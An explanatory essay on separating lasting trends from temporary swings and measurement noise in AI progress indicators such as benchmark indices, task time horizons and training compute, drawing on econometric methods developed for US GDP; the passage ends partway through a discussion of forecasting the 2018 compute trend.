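# Separating lasting progress from temporary swings in measures of AI capability

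## What trend, cycle and noise mean for AI indicators

Measures of AI progress include test scores, the length of tasks that models can complete, the computing power used to train them, and the money that AI companies spend and earn. These measures have risen steeply since the early 2020s, but with flat months followed by sudden jumps. Economists have asked for a century whether changes in national output will last, and the same question applies to each of these jumps. To answer it, economists split a series into a trend, whose changes persist; a cycle, which fades; and noise, which is measurement error.

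The release of OpenAI's model o1 in December 2024 raised such a question. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates models' scores on a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from their results on many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models). GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 126.2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which held the record in June 2024, scores 130.0, so the record had risen by less than four points in fifteen months. A straight line through those two scores reaches about 131.5 by December 2024. o1 scored 142.7, and a smaller related model, o1-mini, had already scored 136.6 in September.

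### Four readings of a surprising score

Suppose a developer releases a model every three months, and the first six score 100, 102, 104, 106, 108 and 110. At that rate, the seventh would score 112, but it scores 118.

The extra six points could be measurement noise, if the test questions happened to suit this model. The next model's error is independent of this one's, so the best forecast returns immediately to the old trend line. The gain could also be a temporary swing, where the model really is that good but for a reason that will fade, such as the developer spending a year's computing budget on one training run. The table assumes that half of what remains of a swing disappears each quarter. A third possibility is a level shift, a one-time jump that the developer keeps, after which growth continues at the old two points per release. The fourth is a slope change, where growth moves to a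 new rate, here eight points per release.

| Reading of the seventh score (118) | Eighth release | Ninth release |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement noise | 114 | 116 |
| Temporary swing | 117 | 117.5 |
| Level shift | 120 | 122 |
| Slope change | 126 | 134 |

A temporary rise above the trend can fade without developers losing any know-how, because new releases stop improving much until the trend catches up.

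A temporary period of fast growth can still leave a lasting gain. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on measurements by the AI-testing nonprofit METR, forecasts that the recent fast growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizable share of spending on compute. If growth then drops to its old rate and the gains stay, the episode is a level shift spread over a couple of years. It would count as a swing only if growth fell below the old rate for long enough to bring capability back to the old trend.

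One more release may not be enough to tell a temporary swing from a lasting change. Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-5.5 Pro, an April 2026 model, runs from 159.0 to 164.9, or about three points either way. With errors of that size, an eighth score of 114 in the invented series would make a slope change very unlikely, but a score of 118 or 119 would fit a swing and a level shift about equally well.

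A one-time jump and a steeper trend can also occur together. Reasoning models, of which o1 was among the first, work through a problem in writing before they answer. By April 2026 there were enough of them to fit a separate trend line, and Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reported both a one-time jump and a trend two to three times as steep on three of the four measures it examined.

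### The basic equation

All four readings fit into one equation:

observed value = trend + cycle + noise

or, for a measurement at time $t$,

$$y_t = \tau_t + c_t + \varepsilon_t$$

The trend $\tau_t$ is where the series would settle once temporary swings had died out. Level shifts and slope changes are both changes in the trend. The cycle $c_t$ is a swing around the trend that fades over months or years and need not be regular. The noise $\varepsilon_t$ is the error in a single measurement, unrelated to the error in the next. A worked example in the statsmodels manual, *Detrending, Stylized Facts and the Business Cycle*, uses this form, with a cycle that random shocks set off and that fades between them. Economists often add a fourth part for seasonal effects, such as higher shop sales at Christmas, which Dagum (2010), in *Time Series Modeling and Decomposition*, traces back to a scheme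 of 1919. Seasonal effects presumably matter very little for benchmark scores.

The equation has no term for some errors. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of test tasks, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 for the length of tasks AI can complete fell from 165 days to 131. Changing the test tasks can alter the slope of the whole trend line, and averaging over more models does not remove that error.

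Only $y_t$ in the equation can be observed. Each date has one observed number and three unknowns (trend, cycle and noise), so infinitely many splits fit any series perfectly. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data of the available kind would determine it without an added assumption. More measurements reduce the error in an estimate only if the quantity is identifiable, so they would not determine the split.

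The research behind the ECI contains a clean example. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, predict the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

$$\sigma(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b))$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty, $\alpha_b$ a slope for the benchmark, and $\sigma$ an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Add ten to every capability and every difficulty, and each difference $C_m - D_b$ stays the same, and with it every predicted score. Halving all capabilities and difficulties while doubling all slopes changes nothing either. No amount of test data could reveal the "true" zero or the "true" unit. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed them by decree, giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of zero and a slope of one. On the public ECI scale Claude 3.5 Sonnet sits at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These choices are harmless for the question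 of acceleration: a shift of the zero drops out of every difference between two models, and a change of unit drops out of the ratio between new and old growth.

There is no similarly harmless convention for separating trend from cycle. If the errors are small, a swing that halves every quarter is easy to tell from a level shift within a year or so, but one that takes a decade to fade looks just like a level shift in three years of data. An analyst has to assume something about how long swings last or how smoothly the trend moves, and the answer depends on that assumption. Dagum warns that an apparent trend may turn out to be one long business cycle as more years of data come in. Pollock, in *Structural Time Series Models*, sees a case for leaving trend and cycle together as a single component. The same difficulty came up when METR studied the pace of progress at Anthropic in the autumn of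 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), one of METR's caveats was that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low. If so, part of any later speed-up is a return to normal.

### Logarithmic scales

The basic equation adds trend, cycle and noise, which suits a quantity that grows by about the same amount each year. Computing power, revenue and task lengths have instead tended to grow by about the same factor each year, so their trend, cycle and noise multiply. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, as Pollock explains, and the basic equation applies again.

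Suppose the longest task that a model can complete doubles each year, from 1 hour to 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours. On an ordinary chart the line bends upward, because the yearly gain rises from 1 hour to 8. In base-2 logarithms the values are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, which form a straight line because the growth rate is constant. A bend in a logarithmic chart therefore marks a change in the growth rate. A 20% error is 12 minutes on a one-hour task and over three hours on a 16-hour task, but the two errors are the same size on a logarithmic scale.

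Whether progress has accelerated depends on the scale. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score $C$ maps fairly well onto METR's task lengths through the formula $\exp(3.69\,C - 4.58)$, which gives hours, or another unit of time if multiplied by a constant. The best models gained about 0.55 points of $C$ a year. This growth is steady in $C$, but by the formula it multiplies task length by 7.6 every year, so analysts could report either a constant pace or explosive growth for the same models.

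Analysts usually pick the scale on which past growth was roughly a straight line and count only departures from that line as changes. Epoch AI therefore takes the logarithm of task lengths but uses the ECI as it is. This choice is a convention, and neither scale is uniquely correct. Epoch AI notes elsewhere that an ECI value is on its own "an abstract number". Two scales that both show roughly straight growth can also disagree on the size of a change. For 2024, Epoch AI estimated an acceleration of 90% on the ECI and 40% on METR's measure.

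Logarithmic charts can also make a change in growth rate hard to see. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* plots the revenue of leading AI companies on a logarithmic scale, and the line looks close to straight. But revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026, so the line is about 1.8 times as steep in early 2026 as in 2024.

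### The series and how they are sampled

Most of the evidence on the pace of AI comes from four kinds of series. One kind is the benchmark index, such as the ECI, which combines many tests because any single test soon stops being informative. Epoch AI points out that a good model and an extremely good one both score 100% on an easy benchmark. Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI, which includes internal benchmarks.

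A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR publishes the standard figures, mostly for software tasks, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tests. Noise can also be large well below 16 hours. The Decoder reported a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with an upper limit of more than 20 hours, in *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

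Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measures an input to progress. Developers seldom publish it for their newest models, so outsiders have to estimate it. The last kind of indicator is financial, and covers what AI companies earn and what they spend on chips and data centres. Listed companies report these figures in their accounts, while those for private companies often become public through press reports.

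Most methods for separating trend from cycle were developed on data that arrive at fixed dates, such as quarterly accounts, but developers release AI models when they choose. Between September 2024 and June 2026, the gap between successive ECI records ranged from 16 to 104 days. METR does not measure every model and may publish a result long after the release, so gaps in its series partly reflect its workload.

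More frequent releases can look like progress. Suppose a developer's internal capability rises by one point a month. Its best public model is on average three months out of date with releases every six months, and one month out of date with releases every two months. Switching to the faster schedule therefore raises the public record by two points on average, although research has not sped up. To guard against this, Epoch AI draws a sloping line between records in one version of its data, where other versions hold the value flat.

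### The frontier series

Most published trend lines use a frontier series, which contains only models that beat every earlier one when they came out. This keeps small and cheap models from lowering the trend line, but it also means the series can only rise.

A frontier series can never fall, because it includes only record scores. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6 on the ECI in March 2025, its May version 143.0 and its June version 145.8. The dip is small enough to be noise, but even a real decline would not have appeared in the series, since only the March version was a record. A temporary swing that fades also appears as a flat stretch. If the seventh score in the invented series was luck, the next model to beat 118 is the eleventh, and the record stays flat for a year while the developer improves at its usual pace.

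The longest real flat stretch in the ECI record came while GPT-4 held the lead, for roughly a year after March 2023. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the next-longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months. Research continued to advance during GPT-4's lead. Anthropic's score rose from 119.5 with Claude 2 in July 2023 to 126.5 with Claude 3 Opus the following February, a seven-point gain that raised the record by 0.3.

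The rule also favours lucky scores. If two models are equally good, the one with the more favourable measurement error is more likely to set a record, so noise in a frontier series does not average out to zero. GPT-5 Pro entered the series in October 2025 with a score of 150.3. GPT-5.1 scored 149.6 five weeks later and was left out, though its 90% interval extends to 150.8. As Epoch AI tests more models, the largest favourable error among them is likely to grow. A sensible check is to repeat the analysis on all the main numbered models of a few developers, whether or not they set records. Epoch AI did this in its 2026 study and reached the same broad conclusions.

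### What depends on the reading

The forecast soon depends on which of the four readings is right. Two years after the surprising score, the invented series stands at about 128 if the jump was noise or a swing, 134 if it was a level shift, and 182 if it was a slope change. A real forecast can miss in the same way, though by less. Ho and colleagues drew the trend line as an analyst would have in September 2024, just before reasoning models arrived, and it was slightly too low for the following year. They chose that date because it was the worst one for the method.

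Investors face the same spread with money at risk. If they buy chips and data centres for a faster trend that turns out to be a one-time jump, those purchases are hard to reverse. In Todd's figures, OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so total revenue grew faster as Anthropic's share rose. Whether the total keeps accelerating depends on whether Anthropic can hold that pace once it makes up most of the market.

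In safety policy, the pace of progress can itself be the quantity to monitor. The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that METR estimated Anthropic's models had improved on the AECI 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, responded that the speed of progress determines how quickly the risks increase. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprinted the statement, in which McCandlish also promised an account of where the company stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing such risks.

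A rule that reacts when the pace of progress doubles needs protection against one lucky score. In the invented series, the latest quarter's gain is four times the usual one whether it reflects trend, cycle or noise. Ho and colleagues tested this kind of alarm on simulated data. It usually detected a true doubling within two or three months, but it also went off 38% of the time on average when progress had not accelerated.

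## US economic output: how trend and cycle are separated, and why methods disagree

Economists developed the standard methods for separating trend from cycle largely on one series, US real gross domestic product (GDP), the inflation-adjusted value of everything the country produces. Quarterly figures go back to 1947. Central banks watch the output gap, the difference between output and its trend, because the right policy depends on it. Lower interest rates can help output recover if it has fallen 3% below an unchanged trend, but they will mostly raise prices if the trend itself has fallen by 3%.

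Even with half a century of good data, economists disagreed about how large the gap between output and its trend was. Two respected methods gave opposite results from the same data, and economists did not work out why until the 2000s.

### A trend that drifts

The simplest trend is a straight line through the logarithm of GDP. It works badly if growth ever slows for good, because output then sinks further below the line every year and the supposed cycle never ends. In the 1980s Andrew Harvey and Peter Clark instead let both the level and the slope of the line move a little each quarter. Orphanides and van Norden (2001), in *The Unreliability of Output Gap Estimates in Real Time*, set out this drifting-trend model, which in the notation of the basic equation reads

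$$y_t = \tau_t + c_t$$

$$\tau_t = \tau_{t-1} + g_{t-1} + \eta_t$$

$$g_t = g_{t-1} + \nu_t$$

$$c_t = \rho_1 c_{t-1} + \rho_2 c_{t-2} + \kappa_t$$

Here $y_t$ is 100 times the logarithm of GDP, so a one-unit change is roughly a 1% change in GDP. This version has no noise term, though some others add one.

The second equation governs the level of the trend, which grows each quarter by the slope $g$ and also receives a shock $\eta$. Each level shock permanently changes output, so it is a small level shift. In the third equation, a shock $\nu$ changes the slope and so affects growth in every later quarter. The last equation describes the cycle, where a shock $\kappa$ sets off a swing that fades. The three shocks are independent of one another and of their own past, and are normally distributed with mean zero and variances $\sigma_\eta^2$, $\sigma_\nu^2$ and $\sigma_\kappa^2$. These variances,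 $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ are the five parameters to estimate. Statisticians call the level and slope equations a local linear trend, and the full model an unobserved-components model because nobody can observe its parts separately.

The cycle depends on its last two values (a second-order autoregression) so that a swing can build up before it fades. Using a version of the model with a fixed slope, Morley, Nelson and Zivot (*Why Are Beveridge-Nelson and Unobserved-Component Decompositions of GDP So Different?*, 2001; final version 2003) estimated $\rho_1$ at 1.53 and $\rho_2$ at −0.61 for US GDP. At these values, the effect of a shock that raises output by 1% today grows to 1.7% after two quarters, drops below 1% in the seventh quarter and is gone after about three and a half years.

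Most of what the model implies about lasting change depends on the variances. If $\sigma_\nu^2$ is zero, the slope never changes and the trend is a random walk with drift, a model forecasters also use for technologies. If $\sigma_\eta^2$ is also zero, the trend is a straight line.

### How the Kalman filter divides a surprise

The Kalman filter is a procedure that works through the series one quarter at a time. It forecasts the trend and the cycle from the previous quarter's estimates, adds them up, and compares the sum with published GDP. The difference is the surprise, and each part of the model moves by a share of it:

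$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{covariance of the part's forecast error with the surprise}}{\text{variance of the surprise}}$$

The more uncertain the forecast of a part was, the larger its share tends to be.

Suppose the forecast for this quarter is 900, made up of a trend of 901 and a cycle of −1, and the published figure is 901.5. Suppose also that the trend and cycle errors are unrelated, with variances of 0.6 and 0.9. The surprise then has a variance of 1.5, so the trend receives 40% of the surprise and the cycle 60%. If growth has been faster than estimated, the forecast of the trend's level was probably too low as well, so the slope's error covaries with the surprise. With a covariance of 0.06, the slope's share is 4%.

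| | Forecast | Revision | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend level | 901.0 | +0.6 | 901.6 |
| Cycle | −1.0 | +0.9 | −0.1 |
| GDP (trend plus cycle) | 900.0 | +1.5 | 901.5 |
| Trend slope, per quarter | 0.80 | +0.06 | 0.86 |

The small revision to the slope adds 2.4% to the projected trend over ten years. The trend estimate is still uncertain after the update, with a standard deviation of 0.6. Since trend and cycle must add up to published GDP, any error in one comes with an equal and opposite error in the other.

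How the filter divides a surprise between trend and cycle depends on the variances of the shocks, which economists usually estimate by maximum likelihood. They run the filter with many candidate values and keep the ones that make the observed surprises most probable. The division therefore depends on what followed earlier surprises. If output usually came back down after a jump, the estimated variance of the cycle shocks will be large, and the filter will attribute most of the next jump to the cycle. A long history with many such episodes makes these estimates much better.

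### The trend as a long-run forecast

In 1981 Stephen Beveridge and Charles Nelson proposed a method that seems to avoid most of this machinery. Their trend is the best forecast of output in the distant future, minus the average growth between now and then:

$$\tau_t = \lim_{M \to \infty} \left( E_t[y_{t+M}] - M\mu \right)$$

where $E_t$ marks a forecast made in quarter $t$ and $\mu$ is average growth per quarter. Whatever part of current output the long-run forecast leaves out is the cycle.

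If 30% of any unusual growth repeats in the next quarter, a surprise gain of 1% today leads to a further 0.3% next quarter, then 0.09%, and so on, for a total of about 1.43%. The trend rises by that full 1.43% at once, but output has risen by only 1% so far, so the good quarter lowers the cycle (output relative to trend) by 0.43%. If 30% of unusual growth instead reversed each quarter, the total would be 0.77%, and the remaining 0.23% of the initial gain would be temporary.

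Morley and colleagues applied both methods to US GDP from 1947 to mid-1998. Their drifting-trend model, with the usual assumption that trend and cycle shocks are uncorrelated, produced a smooth trend and large, slow cycles. In that model, output was typically about 3% away from trend and was below trend throughout the 1990s. The Beveridge–Nelson method produced small, noisy cycles and a trend that accounted for most of the movement in output.

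They then proved that the two methods must agree whenever the underlying statistical model is the same. The disagreement came entirely from assuming zero correlation. When they dropped that assumption, the drifting-trend model reproduced the Beveridge–Nelson cycle almost exactly. The last two rows of the table are based on their estimates.

| | Correlation fixed at zero | Correlation left free |
|---|---|---|
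| Length of a typical cycle | 7.7 years | 2.4 years |
| Standard deviation of trend shocks | 0.69% | 1.24% |
| Correlation of trend and cycle shocks | 0 | −0.91 |
| Change in estimated trend after a 1% surprise | +0.70% | +1.28% |
| Change in estimated cycle after a 1% surprise | +0.30% | −0.28% |

Even in the first column, most of each surprise is attributed to the trend. The cycle still becomes large because it fades slowly, so small additions accumulate.

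A correlation of −0.91 means that an unexpected rise in the trend usually comes with an unexpected fall in the cycle. Morley and colleagues give the invention of the Internet as an example. It immediately raises the output that the economy can eventually reach, but businesses need years to use it, so actual output stays below the new trend until it catches up.

The paper describes its rejection of zero correlation between trend and cycle shocks as strong, but the evidence is weaker than that. The main test has a p-value of 0.048, just under the usual 0.05 cutoff, and even 206 quarters of data leave a wide range of plausible correlations. Economists who add inflation or unemployment to the model have often found a weaker correlation.

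Whether the correlation between trend and cycle shocks can be estimated depends on the form of the cycle. If the cycle were pure noise around a random walk, the data would supply only two useful quantities, the variance of growth and the covariance between growth in neighbouring quarters. The model has three unknowns, the variances of the two shocks and their correlation, so no amount of data could identify the correlation. A second-order cycle supplies just enough extra information to identify it. A drifting slope adds more correlations to estimate, and *The Clark Model with Correlated Components* (Oh and Zivot, 2006) discusses which restrictions are then needed.

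### One break or steady drift

Both methods compared above used a fixed average growth rate for the whole period. US growth slowed around 1973, and Perron and Wada (2009), in *Let's take a break*, argue that the methods disagreed because they ignored this slowdown. When they let the trend's slope change at one breakpoint, the first quarter of 1973, all the methods produced the same cycle. It was larger than earlier estimates and matched the US recession dates set by the National Bureau of Economic Research. The trend was close to two straight lines joined at the breakpoint.

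If a model can fit a lasting slowdown only through shocks to the trend, the estimated variance of those shocks is high. The filter then assigns too much of every surprise to the trend, including surprises from ordinary recessions. Adding one parameter, a change in the trend's slope in 1973, removed the need for those shocks.

Christiano (1988), in *Searching for a Break in GNP*, pointed out that economists had picked 1973 as the break date after looking at the data, and that ordinary significance tests don't account for this. This matters because almost any bumpy series has some date at which its slope seems to change. Christiano concluded that the evidence did not justify rejecting a trend without a break.

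A fair test for a break in trend growth compares the most convincing breakpoint in the real data with the most convincing one in random data. Stock and Watson (1998), in *Median Unbiased Estimation of Coefficient Variance in a Time-Varying Parameter Model*, ran such a test on US GDP per person from 1947 to 1995 and got a p-value of 0.48, meaning that an economy with constant trend growth would show a break at least as convincing about half the time. Data from other countries give stronger evidence of a break. Perron and Wada (2016), in *Measuring business cycles with structural breaks and outliers*, cite an analysis of seven large economies that assumed one common break and placed it, with 90% confidence, between the second quarters of 1972 and 1975.

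Even a statistically significant result would not show whether growth changed once or drifted. Stock and Watson found that tests designed for a single break detect small drifts about as well as tests designed for drift. Researchers may also add breaks as more data become available. Perron and Yamamoto (2020) allow two in US GDP, in 1973 and 2008, and a trend that breaks every few decades starts to resemble a drifting one.

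Perron and Wada's 2016 model covers both cases. In most quarters the slope receives a small shock or none, but occasionally it receives one drawn from a distribution with a much larger variance. Other parts of the model can also have rare large shocks, so it can distinguish several kinds of sudden change. One is a level shift, as when Germany's recorded output jumped in 1991, after reunification, and stayed higher. Another is a temporary drop, such as the deep one caused by the French general strike of May 1968, which reversed almost immediately. A smooth trend handles both badly. For example, when fitted to the German data, it shows a deep recession just before the jump and a short boom just after.

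When Perron and Wada allowed rare large shocks in every part of the model at once, the estimation became unstable, so they allowed such shocks in at most two parts. They also rejected versions in which the estimated slope moved more than the cycle. This rule is sensible, but it reintroduces a judgement about how smooth a trend should be.

### The Hodrick–Prescott filter and its critics

Many economists make that judgement explicitly, with a filter that Robert Hodrick and Edward Prescott proposed in 1981. It picks the trend that minimises

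$$\sum_t (y_t - \tau_t)^2 + \lambda \sum_t \left[ (\tau_t - \tau_{t-1}) - (\tau_{t-1} - \tau_{t-2}) \right]^2$$

The first sum penalises distance from the data, and the second penalises changes in the trend's slope. When $\lambda$ is zero, the trend is the series itself, and as $\lambda$ grows, the trend approaches a straight line. Hodrick and Prescott judged that a large cyclical move in a quarter was about 5% and a large change in trend growth was about one eighth of a percent. The square of the ratio, 1,600, became the standard value of $\lambda$ for quarterly data.

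The filter is a special case of the drifting-trend model. It gives the best estimate of the trend if the level has no shocks of its own, the cycle is pure noise, and the variance of that noise is $\lambda$ times the variance of the slope shocks.

*Why You Should Never Use the Hodrick-Prescott Filter* (Hamilton, 2016; journal version 2018) argues that the filter creates cycles. Stock prices are close to a random walk, meaning that their changes can't be predicted, yet after filtering their cycle looks smooth and highly predictable. The same happens with consumer spending, and the two filtered series seem to predict each other. These patterns come from the filter's formula, which uses later data to place the trend at each date. Run on the full series, the filter shows a flat trend in stock prices through the 2000s and treats the 2008 crash as temporary. When Hamilton used only the data available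 at each date, the trend fell during the crash, because the data did not yet include the recovery.

Hamilton also estimated $\lambda$ from the data for a range of economic series and got values around 1 or lower. When $\lambda$ is 1, the trend hardly differs from the original series. These estimates are stronger evidence against the filter's underlying model, in which cycles are pure noise, than for using a smaller $\lambda$.

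Hamilton instead defines the cycle as a forecast error. A regression predicts output two years ahead from a constant and the four latest quarterly values, and the cycle is what it fails to predict. For a random walk, the method reduces to the change over eight quarters, $y_{t+8} - y_t$. On US employment data, the regression and the eight-quarter change gave very similar results. The forecast horizon is also a choice. Hamilton picked two years because recessions and recoveries are the main reason forecasts fail at that distance, and suggests five years for cycles in debt.

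Moura (2022), in *Why you should never use the Hodrick-Prescott filter*, a comment that borrows Hamilton's title, replies that Hamilton's method shares the Hodrick-Prescott filter's faults because it also imposes patterns on the cycle and its horizon is as arbitrary as $\lambda$. The first fault appears even with a random walk, where two successive eight-quarter changes share seven quarters and so have a correlation of 7/8, although the series itself is unpredictable. Hamilton acknowledges this overlap in a footnote.

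Moura adds that Hamilton's trend lags behind the data. If output jumps by 6% and stays there, the eight-quarter change shows a 6% boom that disappears after two years. Until then, an analyst cannot use this method to tell a lasting shift in level from a cycle.

### How far the latest estimates move

Policymakers need to know the output gap for the current quarter, for which every method has the least information. To measure how much this matters, Orphanides and van Norden applied eight methods to the GDP data published at the time for each quarter from 1966 to 1997, then compared the results with estimates from the data available in 2000. The table shows five of the methods.

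| Method | Typical size of the final gap | Typical revision | Early and final gap have opposite signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 3.9% | 5.1% | 49% of quarters |
| Straight line with a break in 1973 | 2.6% | 1.8% | 22% |
| Hodrick–Prescott filter | 1.7% | 1.8% | 41% |
| Random-walk trend with fixed slope | 2.4% | 2.8% | 42% |
| Drifting-trend model | 2.2% | 1.8% | 34% |

The revisions were about as large as the gaps. When the trend was a straight line, the early estimate put output on the wrong side of it almost half the time. The errors also persisted, so an estimate that was too low in one quarter was usually too low in the next. Central bank staff also used judgement, but their estimates were no better. Revisions to the Federal Reserve's estimates for the 1980s and early 1990s were slightly larger than the gap, and *The Federal Reserve's output gap* finds that revisions since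 then have been about as large as the gap.

Corrections to the GDP figures explain only a small part of this. For the drifting-trend model, they accounted for a typical revision of 0.7%, new parameter estimates for 0.4%, and hindsight for 1.4%. The model could not reliably separate trend from cycle in a given quarter without data from the following years showing whether output came back.

The line with a break had the fewest wrong signs, but Orphanides and van Norden supplied the 1973 break. They let the method use it only from 1977, because they judged that an economist could not reasonably have added it earlier. Formal tests for a break gave similar timing. So for three years after the slowdown, a single straight line was still the sound choice.

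When Orphanides and van Norden added inflation to the drifting-trend model, its estimates of the gap between output and trend became less certain. Inflation tends to rise when output is above trend, so adding it would have cut the average standard error of the gap from 2.3% to 1.9% if the model's parameters had been known exactly. But the extended model has six more parameters, and once they allowed for the uncertainty in all of them, the error was 8.8%, against 2.5% for the simpler model. Even with the simpler model, they could hardly ever tell with 95% confidence whether output was above or below trend.

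### When the estimated drift is zero

Another weakness of the drifting-trend model is that maximum likelihood often estimates the variance of its slope shocks as exactly zero when the true value is small but positive. Statisticians call this the pile-up problem.

The estimated variance of changes in trend growth can be zero even when trend growth is slowly drifting. Quarterly growth is so volatile that the drift barely affects it. In many samples, chance makes growth look as steady as it would with a constant trend, or steadier. The best-fitting variance would then be zero or negative, but a variance cannot be negative, so the procedure stops at zero. The resulting estimate of perfectly constant trend growth comes from the method.

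Stock and Watson studied the problem with a model in which growth in GDP per person is a slowly drifting trend rate plus a temporary part. A drift with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points per quarter would typically move the trend rate by 1.4 points between 1947 and 1995, a large change for an economy that grew by 1.8% a year on average. Yet in simulations with a drift of about that size, one version of maximum likelihood estimated the drift as exactly zero 81% of the time, and another version did so 47% of the time. With no drift, the figures were 96% and 66%. An estimate of zero is therefore only 1.2 to 1.4 times as likely without drift as with it, so it is very weak evidence that the trend rate is stable.

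Shorter series make this worse. The results of these simulations depend on the size of the drift relative to the temporary part of growth, multiplied by the number of observations. With a third as many quarters, about 65, the same drift would give an estimate of zero roughly 91% or 60% of the time, making it hard to distinguish from no drift.

As a remedy, Stock and Watson start from a test for unstable growth. They calculate how large the test result would typically be for each possible amount of drift, and choose the amount for which the actual result would be the median. The estimate is then too high about as often as it is too low. The choice of estimator changes the history of US growth:

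| Estimate of the drift, per quarter | Trend growth in the 1950s | Trend growth, 1990–1995 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (maximum likelihood, first version) | 1.80% | 1.80% |
| 0.04 points (maximum likelihood, second version) | 1.91% | 1.68% |
| 0.13 points (largest median-based estimate) | 2.25% | 1.36% |

The 90% interval around the last estimate runs from 0 to 0.62 points, so 48 years of data are consistent with both a constant trend and one that moves a lot. The remedy can also find too much drift. *Econometric issues with Laubach and Williams estimates of the natural rate* describes a case where the remedy was applied to interest rates using a faulty model. In simulations, this procedure found substantial drift when there was none.

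### What GDP has and AI series lack

Economists disagreed about the trend in US output despite having a long record. Morley and colleagues had more than 51 years of quarterly figures, long enough for six or seven cycles of the length their first model found. Economists could estimate how persistent a swing was only because they had seen many times how output behaved after a fall. Reasoning models arrived in late 2024, so by December 2026 any temporary swing they caused in measures of AI capability had had about two years to fade. That is less time than economists needed after 1973 before they could reasonably add a break in that year to the GDP trend.

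Newer methods still need a lot of data. The persistence of swings may change over time, and Andrews (2024) provides confidence intervals for that case that are valid whether shocks fade or last. The method fits a separate regression around each date, so it needs many observations close to every date of interest.

Uneven spacing is a smaller obstacle than the short history. If a quarter has no observation, the Kalman filter carries its forecast forward, and the estimates become less certain until the next figure arrives. This works as long as the gaps are unrelated to the results. Statistical agencies publish GDP whether the quarter was good or bad, but a frontier series has a gap wherever a model failed to set a record. The remaining surprises are therefore mostly positive, while the filter treats positive and negative surprises as equally likely.

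## Training compute since 2012: a fast growth rate that did not last

Training compute has a far shorter record than GDP, but one early estimate of its growth is now old enough to check. In OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown by a factor of about 11.5 a year. Since then, the factor has been closer to five.

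### How OpenAI measured the trend

Amodei and Hernandez plotted 15 fairly well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time and were described in enough detail to estimate that compute. The series runs from AlexNet, an image-recognition network from September 2012, to AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, two game-playing systems that DeepMind published in late 2017.

"AI and Compute" counted the arithmetic operations in a training run directly where possible. Otherwise, it multiplied the number of chips by their speed, the training time and an assumed utilization rate, usually a third. For AlexNet, which trained for five or six days on two graphics chips, the two methods agreed to within 10%, at about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. The estimates were meant to be accurate to within a factor of two or three, which is good enough for a series that rises 300,000-fold.

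The highest points were less reliable than AlexNet's. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero learned by playing against themselves, and simulating the games took most of AlphaGo Zero's compute. The estimate for the next largest entry, Google's translation system, includes a guessed multiplier of about 32 because the production version used far more data than the version with published details. The entry below it is a Google project that trained 12,800 small networks in search of a good design, all of which Amodei and Hernandez counted as one run.

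### Extending the line to GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, 125.5 months after AlexNet. Epoch AI estimates AlexNet's training compute at 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations and GPT-4's at 2.1 × 10²⁵. At the 2018 rate, the largest run at GPT-4's date would have used

$$4.7 \times 10^{17} \times 2^{125.5/3.4} \approx 6 \times 10^{28}$$

operations, about 2,900 times GPT-4's estimated compute. The actual doubling time between the two models was 4.9 months. A difference of a month and a half looks small, but the 2018 line passes GPT-4's level in December 2019, more than three years early.

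Most of this error had built up by 2020. In 2021 Alex Lyzhov added seven later models to OpenAI's data and argued that growth had stalled. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) reports Lyzhov's main comparison, that GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero in 2017. At the 2018 rate, it would have needed almost 600 times as much. A trend line drawn from AlexNet at that rate was already about 200 times too high when GPT-3 came out, and the error grew by a further factor of 14 between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

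In 2018, a rough cost calculation would have cast doubt on the forecast. OpenAI put the hardware for the largest runs at a few million dollars. If compute had kept growing at the same rate after AlphaGo Zero, it would have risen another 560,000-fold by March 2023. Even with chips ten times cheaper per operation, the hardware for one run would have cost between $50 billion and $500 billion. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, warned within two months that experiments growing this fast would soon become unaffordable. OpenAI also expected cost to limit the trend eventually, but it thought several more years were possible and that it would be a mistake to be confident of an early stop.

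### How wide the forecast should have been

OpenAI gave no error range for future compute. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, provide a way to calculate one. They model the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

This is the drifting-trend model with a fixed slope $\mu$ and no cycle, so every shock $n_t$ is permanent. The shocks have standard deviation $\sigma$.

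The usual estimate of $\mu$ is the average of the last $m$ yearly changes. The intermediate values cancel when these changes are added, so the estimate depends only on the first and last values. In OpenAI's series, AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero alone would determine the growth rate.

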